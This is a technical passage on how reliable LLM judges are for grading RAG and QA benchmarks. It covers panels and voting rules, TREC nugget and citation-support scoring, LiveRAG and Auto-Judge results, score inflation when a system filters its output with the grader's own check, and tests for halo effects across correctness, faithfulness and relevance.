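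People's errors are less similar than the models' were. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three entailment datasets, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.1. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, so it doesn't account for habits that particular people share.

The problem persists with newer models. Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the test in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* with 32 judges from ten companies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The panel provided 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI.

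Li and colleagues also measured how closely the split in the judges' votes matched the split among the 100 human annotators. On this measure, the panel did as well as about 2.3 randomly chosen annotators on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. This measure is more relevant when a benchmark is meant to measure how disputed an answer is, while the number of effective votes matters more for a factual question with one right answer.

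The judges in these experiments had no reference answers. Providing them could raise or lower the correlation between the judges' errors. A good reference settles many cases where judges might otherwise share a misconception, but a faulty one can mislead the whole panel.

There is little evidence on panels for RAG. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* includes 200 answers to technical-support questions from TechQA, but tests only single judges on them. The best judge matched the human three-level label on 68.0% of answers. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.620, compared with 0.562 between human annotators. Even if a panel had been tested, a modest gain would be hard to detect with human labels this noisy.

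### When no one knows which judge is best

Comparing a panel with its best member is somewhat unfair, because a developer can identify that member only after people have labelled some answers. Without labels, the realistic alternative to a panel is an arbitrarily chosen judge. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member, and the panel in *Replacing Judges with Juries* beat its average member on every QA dataset. A panel is therefore a sensible default for a developer without labels, although the developer can't tell how accurate it is.

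A benchmark that corrects its judge against human labels already has the labels it needs to compare judges. Suppose a panel and a single judge differ in accuracy by 6.5 points, as on SNLI, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of answers. With 200 labelled answers, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ± 5.3 points, just narrow enough to show which is better. Smaller differences would need more labels but also matter less. The developer should estimate the chosen judge's error rates on a separate set of labelled answers, because the winner of a comparison tends to look more accurate on the labels used to choose it than it really is.

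The same labels can help choose a panel. Li, Yu and Li examined every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges, on the three entailment datasets and a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. The most accurate judges made many of the same mistakes, and combining them never gave the best panel. Replacing up to two of them with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%.

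These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items. The risk of overstating them is greater with the few hundred labels that a QA benchmark usually has. If two judges each misgrade 20 of 200 answers and their error correlation is 0.39, they share about nine errors. Three more or fewer shared errors would change the estimated correlation by 0.17.

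### Choosing different judges for each answer

A judge that is good at short answers may be poor at long ones, so the best panel could vary from answer to answer. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Jury-on-Demand, which chooses a panel for each answer. For each of ten judges, a small classifier predicts whether the judge's score will match a human's, using features of the question, passages and answer such as length, readability, topic and number of named entities. The system then averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

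They tested the system on groundedness, their term for faithfulness, using about 9,200 labelled answers from three datasets. The labels in CAQA show whether a cited text supports the answer, and those in HaluEval and RAGTruth show whether the answer contains invented content. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how often two sets of scores put a pair of answers in the same order.

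| Method | All three | CAQA | HaluEval | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| All ten judges, weighted by regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| All ten judges, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Jury-on-Demand had the highest overall correlation, but most of its advantage over the best single judge came from CAQA. On the other two datasets, the two were within 0.01 of each other. The equal-weight panel did worse than the best single judge on every dataset, probably because three of its ten members had correlations near 0.1 or below. A panel needs some way to filter out poor judges, and a simple regression provided much of the benefit here.

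Selecting judges also can't help when every judge does badly. All three judges that Li and colleagues examined in detail did worse on longer answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance fell the most, because it often gave full marks to long answers that the passages didn't support. Jury-on-Demand learned to avoid selecting Gemini for long answers, but its scores for them were still less accurate than for short ones.

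Training used 60% of the labelled data, or about 5,500 answers for groundedness, and tuning used another 20%. That much labelling is practical only if the classifiers work on new datasets. To test this, the researchers held out one dataset at a time from training and evaluated the classifiers on it. Jury-on-Demand beat the equal-weight panel on all three datasets for the relevance of retrieved passages and on three of four for the groundedness of summaries. On the fourth, SummEval, its tau was 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the equal-weight panel. The researchers did not run this test on the groundedness of RAG answers, so a developer would need fresh labels to rely on Jury-on-Demand for that task.

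### When most judges accept bad answers

Majority voting can make judgments less accurate if each judge misses most bad answers. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People had labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback.

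The effect of voting is easiest to see with three such judges whose errors are independent. Suppose each accepts 96% of right answers and rejects 25% of wrong ones, and the system they grade answers correctly 92.5% of the time.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 96.0% | 25.0% | 94.4% |
| Majority of three | 99.5% | 15.6% | 98.4% |
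| Reject if any judge rejects | 88.5% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

The majority vote is better than one judge at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones, because two of the three judges rarely reject the same wrong answer. Its accuracy estimate is also further from the true 92.5% than the single judge's. If any one judge can veto an answer, the panel catches more wrong answers but also rejects more right ones, so the reported accuracy is now too low. If the judges' errors were correlated, both rules would differ less from a single judge.

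Jain and colleagues compared these approaches by how far each estimate of a model's share of valid feedback was from the human figure.

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing badly formatted verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four of the 14 judges, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human-labelled sets | 15.8 |
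| Regression with five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

Nearly 10% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and the majority rule counted these as votes against the feedback. As a result, formatting problems caused more of the majority rule's error than the judges' leniency did. The veto rule counts only explicit rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affected it.

The four-vote veto accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback. At these rates, its two kinds of error cancel out when about 94% of the feedback is valid, and for five of the six labelled models the valid share was between 92.8% and 95.4%. If a RAG system were right 70% of the time and the rates stayed the same, its accuracy estimated from the veto would be 87.6%. The researchers also needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold, so the veto does not remove the need for labelling.

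The regression estimates each judge's true positive and true negative rates together with each system's accuracy. It uses the same relationship as the correction formula for a single judge, but fits it to all 14 judges and all 14 systems at once. The human labels help prevent estimates that are too high. The regression was about as accurate as the veto with one labelled set, and more accurate than the veto with additional sets.

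Its advantage with five sets is probably smaller than the table suggests. Using five of the six labelled sets for fitting leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average over six single errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. Labelling a set also takes a lot of work, since each contained roughly 1,000 pieces of feedback. Once the sets are labelled, a developer can evaluate a new system without labelling any of its outputs, provided the judges' error rates are the same for that system. Fiedler's results with MMLU-Pro show that this assumption can fail badly.

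Judges with a reference answer may have the opposite weakness. The yes/no judge that Feng and colleagues tested rarely accepted wrong answers but rejected about a fifth of correct ones. If three such judges erred independently and any one could veto an answer, they would reject nearly half of all correct answers. The best voting rule therefore depends on the judges' error rates for the axis being scored. A RAG benchmark might reasonably use a majority vote for correctness, where the judges have a reference, and a veto for faithfulness, where they don't.

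No voting rule can correct a mistake that every judge makes. In *Beyond Consensus*, all 14 judges missed 26% of the invalid feedback, even after the repairs. Human annotators who see only disputed answers would never find such cases, so the human-labelled sample also needs some answers that the whole panel accepted.

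## Judging long answers with citations in the TREC RAG track and LiveRAG

The question "What did Marie Curie win her Nobel Prizes for?" takes several sentences to answer, and no short reference answer covers every good response. A single verdict would also not show which facts are missing and which citations are wrong. Benchmarks for long answers therefore split grading into many small verdicts.

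The most detailed comparisons of human and LLM grading for long answers with citations come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2024 RAG track gave systems 301 questions from Bing's search logs and allowed up to 400 words per answer. GPT-4o could grade every answer, but NIST's trained assessors graded only those from 45 systems on a few dozen questions.

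### Scoring an answer by its facts and its citations

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, which automates a method that TREC introduced in 2003. GPT-4o reads passages relevant to the question and lists up to 30 nuggets (single facts). It labels each one "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is merely useful, then keeps the top 20. Finally, it marks whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

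Suppose a system answers the question about Curie in four sentences:

| Sentence | Does the cited passage support it? |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie won the 1903 physics prize for research on radiation. | Fully |
| She shared it with her husband, Pierre. | Fully |
| In 1911 she won the chemistry prize for discovering polonium and radium. | Partly (the passage mentions only radium) |
| Nobody before her had won two Nobel Prizes. | No citation |

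The nugget list might look like this:

| Nugget | Importance | Present in the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The 1903 physics prize was for research on radiation | Vital | Fully |
| She shared the 1903 prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel | Vital | Partly |
| The 1911 chemistry prize was for discovering polonium and radium | Vital | Fully |
| The 1911 prize also recognised her isolation of radium | Vital | No |
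| She was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes | Okay | Fully |

The track's main nugget score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully present, here 2/4 = 0.50. One verdict can change a single answer's score considerably. If the judge wrongly marked the missing Becquerel nugget as fully present, the score would rise to 0.75.

For citations, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall divides it by the number of sentences:

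weighted precision = (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83

weighted recall = (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.63

The sentence about 1911 earns full credit for its nugget even though the passage it cites never mentions polonium, because the nugget score measures only what the answer contains. The support score measures whether the citations back up the answer.

Benchmarks define support differently, which matters most for sentences with several citations. Suppose a sentence says that Curie won prizes in 1903 and 1911 and cites one passage about each. The 2024 RAG track judged only the first cited passage, to save work, so the sentence would score 0.5. RAGTIME, a TREC track on writing reports, counts a sentence as supported only if every citation supports it independently (*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, 2026), so it would score 0. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asks systems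 to write the related-work section of a scientific paper. Its claim-coverage measure requires the cited sources to support all the claims together, so the sentence would score 1. Human agreement measured under one of these definitions is therefore weak evidence of agreement under the others.

### GPT-4o and the NIST assessors

To test the nugget scores, NIST's assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets for 36 questions and wrote their own lists for another 20. Editing took about an hour per question, and writing a list from scratch took about two and a half hours. The assessors then checked the answers against the lists without seeing any LLM output.

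On the 36 questions with edited lists, the fully automatic scores ranked the 45 systems much as the human scores did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.887. If ties are ignored, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 94% of system pairs. When the systems were ranked on each question separately, tau averaged only 0.490, which corresponds to agreement on about 75% of pairs.

On the 20 questions with fully human lists, tau for whole systems was 0.727. The smaller number of questions explains part of the drop, since tau was 0.826 on 20 of the questions with edited lists. The rest may be due to anchoring, because an assessor who starts from GPT-4o's list may end up with a similar one.

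Much of the disagreement about single answers came from the lists. When GPT-4o only checked answers against the edited lists, average tau within a question rose from 0.490 to 0.662. For large evaluations, Pradeep and colleagues suggest having people write or edit the lists and an LLM check the answers, since each list has to be prepared only once but checked against every answer.

GPT-4o was still stricter than the assessors when it checked answers. With the edited lists, the assessors marked 35.6% of nuggets as fully present, GPT-4o marked 27.2%, and both marked the same 23.8%. If partial matches count as absent, as they do in the main score, GPT-4o therefore accepted about 67% of the nuggets that the assessors accepted and rejected about 95% of those they rejected, with a kappa of about 0.65.

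On citations, GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. Thakur and colleagues compared its labels with those that assessors assigned from scratch to 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its first cited passage. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same one of three labels for 56% of pairs, and the published label counts imply a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o agreed with only about 40% of the assessors' "unsupported" labels. Its average support score across all pairs was 0.64, compared with 0.53 from the assessors. A single correction factor for GPT-4o as a judge would therefore make one of the two scores worse.

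The assessors were not a perfect standard either. Another person re-judged 537 of their disagreements with GPT-4o without seeing the earlier labels. In the from-scratch condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%, and chose the third label otherwise. If this person was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessor were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o was correct on about 78% of all pairs and the assessors on about 70%.

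That assumption is generous because it relies on one person's judgment, and the first two judges could have made the same mistakes. But the human assessors clearly made some errors. They overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they knew the topic. GPT-4o sometimes missed an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit to a passage that was only on the same topic.

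A second LLM, Llama 3.1 405B, also sided with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch disagreements. This is weaker evidence than the second human's verdicts because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### Why system rankings agree when single verdicts do not

GPT-4o and the assessors had low agreement on single citations, but their support scores ranked whole systems similarly, with a tau above 0.79. Most of this difference comes from averaging scores over many questions.

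The simple model that explained the CoMPASS correlations, in which each score is true quality plus an independent error, also works here. If the variance of each error is v times the variance in quality between systems, the correlation between the human and LLM scores, averaged over n questions, is:

correlation = 1 / (1 + v/n)

For normally distributed scores, a correlation of r corresponds to a Kendall's tau of (2/π) × arcsin(r). Setting v to 0.44 reproduces the nugget study's average tau of 0.49 for single questions, and the formula then predicts the figures for more questions:

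| Questions averaged | Correlation in the model | Tau in the model | Observed tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 (fitted) | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The model is crude but comes close. Even a judge that is often wrong about single answers should therefore show high agreement on the ranking of systems, so this agreement isn't evidence that the single verdicts are good. Pradeep and colleagues likewise call their framework inadequate for debugging individual answers.

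Leniency that applies equally to all systems doesn't change their ranking either, but a judge's bias toward one system's style does. Adding more questions doesn't correct this bias, because it recurs on each one.

The 2025 RAG track replaced short questions with requests that run two or three sentences and cover several topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for the track's retrieval scores, where LLM and human assessments agreed closely on whole systems, with more scatter on single requests. Four LLMs generated the nugget lists, but GPT-4.1 both merged them and checked the answers against the merged list, so a misreading by GPT-4.1 could affect both steps.

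### LiveRAG's claims and cut-offs

The 2025 LiveRAG competition had reference answers because a program generated its questions and answers together from web documents. Twenty-five teams each answered 500 questions within two hours, and all used the same 10-billion-parameter model to write their answers. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers.

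For correctness, the judge splits the reference answer into claims and labels each as direct, useful or useless. It then gives each direct or useful claim 1 if the system's answer entails it, 0 if the answer is neutral and −1 if the answer contradicts it. Coverage combines the averages:

coverage = 0.7 × average for direct claims + 0.3 × average for useful claims

The judge also splits the system's answer into claims and computes how much of it is relevant:

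relatedness = direct claims / (direct claims + useless claims)

Correctness is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, rescaled to run from −1 to 2. Suppose an answer entails both direct claims in the reference, entails one useful claim and contradicts the other. Its coverage is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70. Coverage would have been 0.85 if the answer had omitted the second useful claim instead of contradicting it. If the answer makes three direct claims and one useless one, its relatedness is 0.75 and the harmonic mean is 0.72. Coverage can be negative, in which case a harmonic mean makes little sense, and the published formulas include no rule for that case.

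The faithfulness score takes the best entailment verdict that each claim in the answer gets from any passage, then averages these verdicts over the claims. A claim therefore counts as supported if one passage supports it, even if another contradicts it. To limit costs, the judge was given only the first 300 words of an answer and the first ten passages. One team gave its model 50 passages, so some of the claims in its answers may have been supported by passages that the judge was not given.

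Two LiveRAG teams had faithfulness scores of −0.91 and −0.99. Under the published formula, a claim scores −1 only if every passage contradicts it, and 0 if the passages don't address it. Carmel and colleagues attribute one team's negative score to heavily truncated passages, but missing evidence should have produced a score near 0. The software probably also gave −1 to claims that the passages didn't address.

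In the second stage, annotators graded answers from the 13 leading teams to 105 shared questions. They scored coverage, relatedness and general quality from 0 to 2, and the organisers combined the three into one ranking score. This score had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 with the LLM's correctness score. The same four teams led on both scores, but in a different order.

Much of that correlation comes from the gap between those four teams and the rest. Among the other nine, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.47. Nine teams are too few for a precise estimate, but the 0.88 is not good evidence that the LLM can reliably compare two similar systems. The LLM's scores also determined which teams the annotators graded, so the annotators may never have seen answers that the LLM wrongly scored low.

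The annotators did not grade faithfulness at all. It contributed to the final automatic evaluation without any published comparison with human labels.

### Auto-Judge and its test of judges across tracks

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared test for LLM judges. Its pilot data contain 15,995 answers from 163 runs submitted to three TREC 2025 tracks: RAG, RAGTIME and DRAGUN. DRAGUN reports help readers assess whether a news article is credible. Human assessments cover all 30 DRAGUN topics, but only 22 of the 105 in RAG and 16 of the 122 in RAGTIME.

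A judge receives the questions and cited answers and must return a score for each system. It can also return its nuggets and labels for individual answers, which helps locate errors. The organisers then measure how well its ranking of systems matches the official one, how often its labels match human labels, and how often it picks the same answer in a pair. Developers can submit the judge as software so that the organisers can rerun it on new or altered data.

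Farzi and colleagues designed the resource around four hazards:

- Circularity arises when a system uses the same kind of checks as its judge.
- Overfitting arises when a model or developer has seen the test labels. Judges can therefore run before the human labels exist, and the organisers keep the official scores secret.
- Self-preference arises when a judge favours text from its own model family. Developers can run the same judge with different underlying models to look for it.
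- Content manipulation means text written to influence the judge. The organisers can alter the cited documents to see whether a judge's scores change.

The resource can be used for tests of manipulation, but the published baselines include only correlations, so they don't yet show how judges perform in such tests. The table gives Kendall's tau with the official rankings. RAGTIME's combined score is the harmonic mean of nugget coverage and sentence support.

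| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME nugget coverage | RAGTIME combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching and answer length, no LLM | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, one overall grade | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, one overall grade | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 grade plus Llama 3.1 citation check | – | – | – | 0.58 |

These are old models with simple prompts, so the figures don't set a limit on what judges can do. The differences between columns are more informative, because the baseline without an LLM was the worst judge on RAG and RAGTIME but the best on DRAGUN. A judge chosen by validating on one kind of long answer can therefore be the wrong choice for another.

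All the judges also did worse at ranking the top systems. On RAG, Qwen2.5 had a tau of 0.51, but this fell to 0.33 when tau was weighted toward those systems.

Llama's better results on RAGTIME call for caution because another Llama model produced the official scores they were measured against. The track's overview describes mostly manual grading for shorter reports and automatic grading for longer ones, both using human-curated nuggets. Farzi and colleagues suggest that the shared model family explains Llama's advantage. Agreement with these scores partly measures similarity to another LLM judge.

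Even similar judges can produce different rankings, though. The Llama 3.1 citation check reused the official judge's prompt, but its tau with the official sentence-support ranking was only 0.47. Farzi and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a different Llama version and a different way of combining the verdicts.

### When a system contains its own judge

A RAG system can check its draft before answering and delete any sentence that the cited passage doesn't support. This design is sensible, but it causes a problem if the benchmark scores answers with the same check.

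A hypothetical judge accepts 96% of supported sentences, rejects 80% of unsupported ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same sentence. Two systems each draft 100 sentences and delete those the judge rejects.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences in the draft | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sentences left after filtering | 80.8 | 65.6 |
| Share of those that are supported | 95% | 88% |
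| Score from the same judge | 100% | 100% |

Filtering improved both systems, but the judge can no longer distinguish between them because it accepts every remaining sentence from both. That includes the unsupported sentences, so its true negative rate on these answers is zero. Applying the old error rates in the correction formula would give (1 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.76, or 105%. Correcting the judge's scores would require new human labels from the filtered output, and if its true negative rate really is zero, even those labels can't make the scores useful.

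Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, found a similar pattern with a purpose-built system. Filtering its citations with the grader's own check raised its automatic citation-support score on RAGTIME from 0.83 to 0.99. The filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99, so the automatic scores hardly separated them. On the 2025 RAG track, where people judged the citations, the scores still separated the team's methods, ranging from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks have different questions and measures, so the gap between their scores is not a direct estimate of the inflation.

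Some of the improvement was probably real. When the researchers read one filtered and one unfiltered report, they disagreed about which had more relevant facts, but one of them found the filtered report's citations more faithful.

Nuggets can leak in a similar way. In another experiment, the system received the exact nuggets used in grading, and its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. People wrote those nuggets, but nuggets drafted by an LLM may be easier for a system to predict, even if nobody intends to exploit the test.

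Evaluation can be circular even when a judge agrees closely with humans on older systems. Dietz and colleagues cite earlier work by Clarke and Dietz on a judge that grades the relevance of documents. Its tau with human rankings fell from 0.89 to 0.63 once systems used the judge's labels to reorder their results, and to 0.38 among the top ten. A validation sample should therefore include systems with built-in judges. A benchmark can also reduce the risk by keeping its nuggets secret and grading with a model that the systems didn't use.

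### Three judges and two annotators

People also differ in how strictly they read a citation. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three LLM judges read each video's transcript, title, description and upload date to decide whether the video supported the claim. They found 3.7% to 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject.

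Two people labelled samples of these claims. The table shows how often each judge agreed with each of them.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

For GPT-5.2 and Grok, changing the annotator made about as much difference as changing the judge, or more. However, the annotators labelled different sets of claims, so annotator 1 may have been more lenient or had harder cases. They agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims that both labelled. Annotator 1 accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think GPT-5.2 applied a stricter standard for what counts as overstating a source. A written rule for overstatement would do more to resolve this disagreement than adding a fourth judge.

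The samples also don't show which judge's overall rate is right. Each contained about equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, whereas Gemini accepted about 95% of claims in the full data. Annotator 2 found no unsupported claims among the 50 or so that Gemini had accepted, but with a sample that small, up to 7% of all the claims Gemini accepted could still be unsupported. When the claims that Gemini correctly rejected are added, the true share of unsupported claims could be from about 4.5% to 11%.

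False alarms also matter more in the full data. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected five of the 55 claims that annotator 2 considered supported. At that rate, if 95 of 100 claims were supported, GPT-5.2 would raise about nine false alarms, compared with five real failures. A balanced sample therefore needs reweighting before using its labels to correct a reported rate.

### Checking the nuggets, the claims and the support verdicts

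An LLM judge of long answers needs to be compared with people at several steps, because errors at different steps can cancel, whereas for short answers it is enough to compare its verdict with a person's. Suppose people list ten vital facts and an answer contains six, for a score of 0.60. If the LLM's list leaves out two of the missing facts, the score rises to 6/8, or 0.75. If the LLM then recognises only five of the six facts present, the score falls to 0.63, close to the human score. With the same list and the same rate of recognition, an answer containing all ten facts would score about 0.83 instead of 1, because leaving facts off the list doesn't raise the score of an answer that contains them all.

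To check the nugget list, people can write their own lists for a sample of questions before seeing the LLM's, then count the vital facts it missed and the unimportant ones it called vital. On the 36 questions with edited lists in the 2024 track, GPT-4o labelled 66% of its nuggets vital, compared with 61% after editing. Checking whether the judge recognises nuggets in answers requires separate labels, because the judge can match too strictly even when the list is good.

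Claim splitting can change a faithfulness score even if every later verdict is correct. "Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1912" has one wrong date. It scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim and 1 out of 2 as two claims. A judge that separates each prize from its year might give it 3 out of 4. People should compare the extracted claims with the original answer and mark claims that are missing, are invented or still contain several facts. LiveRAG's annotators scored whole answers, so their grades don't measure how well the splitting worked. The video audit dropped claims that were shorter than 60 characters or cited more than one video, so its agreement figures don't apply to such claims.

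For the support verdicts, annotators need the same passages and the same definition of partial support as the judge, but they shouldn't see its label. NIST's assessors agreed exactly with GPT-4o 72% of the time when they could see its label, and 56% when they couldn't. Anchoring is a likely cause of the difference, although the two figures come from different questions. The sample also needs to include sentences with several citations, which the 2024 track judged only by their first citation.

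All these labels are clustered by question, because every answer to a question shares one nugget list and often the same passages, so even thousands of verdicts on 22 questions test only 22 lists. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole questions, and a developer with a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding questions than from adding answers to the same ones.

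## Testing whether a judge scores correctness, faithfulness and relevance separately

A judge's overall impression of an answer can influence all its scores, even when it checks every claim and citation. Developers usually look for this by correlating the correctness, faithfulness and relevance scores, but in RAG that correlation depends heavily on which answers the benchmark contains.

Suppose a judge never makes a mistake, and two benchmarks each contain 100 answers. Retrieval works well in Benchmark A, while Benchmark B includes many outdated passages. All the numbers are invented.

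| Answers | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | 75 | 40 |
| Right but unsupported | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong but supported | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 15 | 20 |
| Correlation between correctness and faithfulness | 0.69 | 0.17 |

Correctness and faithfulness differ only when an answer gives a correct fact from training that the passages don't support, or faithfully copies a false passage. Good retrieval makes both rare. A judge with a strong halo effect might produce a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores on Benchmark B, which is three times the true value but lower than a perfect judge's correlation on Benchmark A.

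No fixed threshold can therefore separate good judges from bad ones, and the correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 between ClawTrack's axes can't be used as a standard for RAG.

### Systems that improve on one axis only

Correctness and faithfulness do diverge in real systems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined three RAG models trained with reinforcement learning and found that they answered accurately but often failed to use the retrieved evidence properly in their reasoning. Requiring proper use of evidence in the reasoning is stricter than the faithfulness most benchmarks score, because a passage can support the final answer even if the model didn't use it in its reasoning.

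*RAGentA* (Besrour, He and colleagues, 2025) provides an example closer to ordinary benchmark scores. Its system, built for the LiveRAG competition, uses four cooperating agents to filter documents, write an answer with citations and fill gaps. The paper compares this system with a simple RAG system on 500 synthetic questions, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. The four-agent system scored 10.7% higher on faithfulness (0.704 versus 0.636) and 1.1% higher on correctness (0.835 versus 0.826).

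These percentages exaggerate both gains because the scales include negative numbers. Faithfulness runs from −1 to 1 and correctness from −1 to 2. If both scales started at 0, the same gains would be 4.2% and 0.5%. As a share of each scale's full range, they are 3.4% and 0.3%.

The gap between the two gains is still some evidence against a pure halo effect, since a judge with only one overall impression would probably have raised both scores by similar amounts. But it doesn't show that the faithfulness score is valid, because the new system adds a citation after each factual statement, and a judge that rewards citations without checking them could produce the same result.

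### When one axis includes another

Axes can also overlap because of how a benchmark defines them. *RAGtifier* (2025), another LiveRAG entry, gives a correct answer 2 points for correctness, but only 1 if it includes irrelevant content. Irrelevant content therefore lowers the correctness score by a third of the scale, so correctness and relevance would correlate even with a perfect judge.

*RAGentA*, by Besrour and colleagues, uses nearly the same scale as *RAGtifier*, but its lowest score, −1, means that the response doesn't answer the question at all rather than that the answer is incorrect. This leaves no clear score for a relevant answer with the wrong date. A judge that gives such an answer a low score may be measuring correctness, relevance or both.

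The answer judge in *The RAT* combines even more qualities, because its single verdict on relevance also depends on completeness and correct use of the documents. A "No" could mean that any of these is missing. No correlation test can separate qualities that share one verdict, so a developer would first have to ask the judge about each quality separately.

A faithfulness metric can also penalise content that a benchmark is meant to allow. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested the faithfulness metric from RAGAS on 20 responses, five of which a person had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1 because it counted advice, arithmetic on figures from the context and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If any score below 1 counts as a failure, its verdict matches the person's on 15 of the 20 responses, but kappa is 0 because RAGAS fails every response. Twenty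 responses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a benchmark needs a rule for each of these kinds of content.

### Four tests and what they need

Once the definitions are distinct, four tests can help to show whether the judge keeps the axes apart.

| Test | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw correlation | One judge's scores on different axes | Only the judge's scores |
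| Residual halo | The same scores after removing the answer's true quality | Human labels or a statistical model of quality |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Agreement on the same axis and across different axes | At least two different graders |
| Minimal edits | Scores before and after a change that should affect one axis | Edits that people have checked |

### What raw correlations can reveal

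Very high correlations between criteria can signal a halo effect, though they don't prove one. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot requests. Four judges compared each response with a baseline model's on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The average rank correlation exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

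Some of this overlap could be real, since better chatbots may be better on several criteria at once. But correctness and style are different enough that a correlation this high suggests the judge hardly distinguishes them. The four judges, which include GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old, so the correlation is weak evidence about current models.

A low correlation isn't proof of separation either, because random errors in the scores also reduce it. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which Feuer and colleagues also use, adjusts for this. It treats each question as a test item and compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

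HTMT = average correlation between items on different criteria / √(average correlation within criterion 1 × average correlation within criterion 2)

Suppose a judge scores correctness and style, and its scores for different questions correlate at 0.30 within each criterion and at 0.27 between the two criteria. The ratio of the second correlation to the first is 0.90, above the usual limit of 0.85, even though 0.27 looks low on its own. One question's correctness score predicts another question's style score almost as well as it predicts that question's correctness score.

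The researchers also used a regression to test whether the overall verdicts followed from the five criteria. The criteria left unexplained 26% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and up to 90% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. They interpret this as judges departing from their own rubric, though random variation in the verdicts would also be unexplained. A RAG benchmark can avoid the problem by calculating the overall score from the axis scores, as ClawTrack does.

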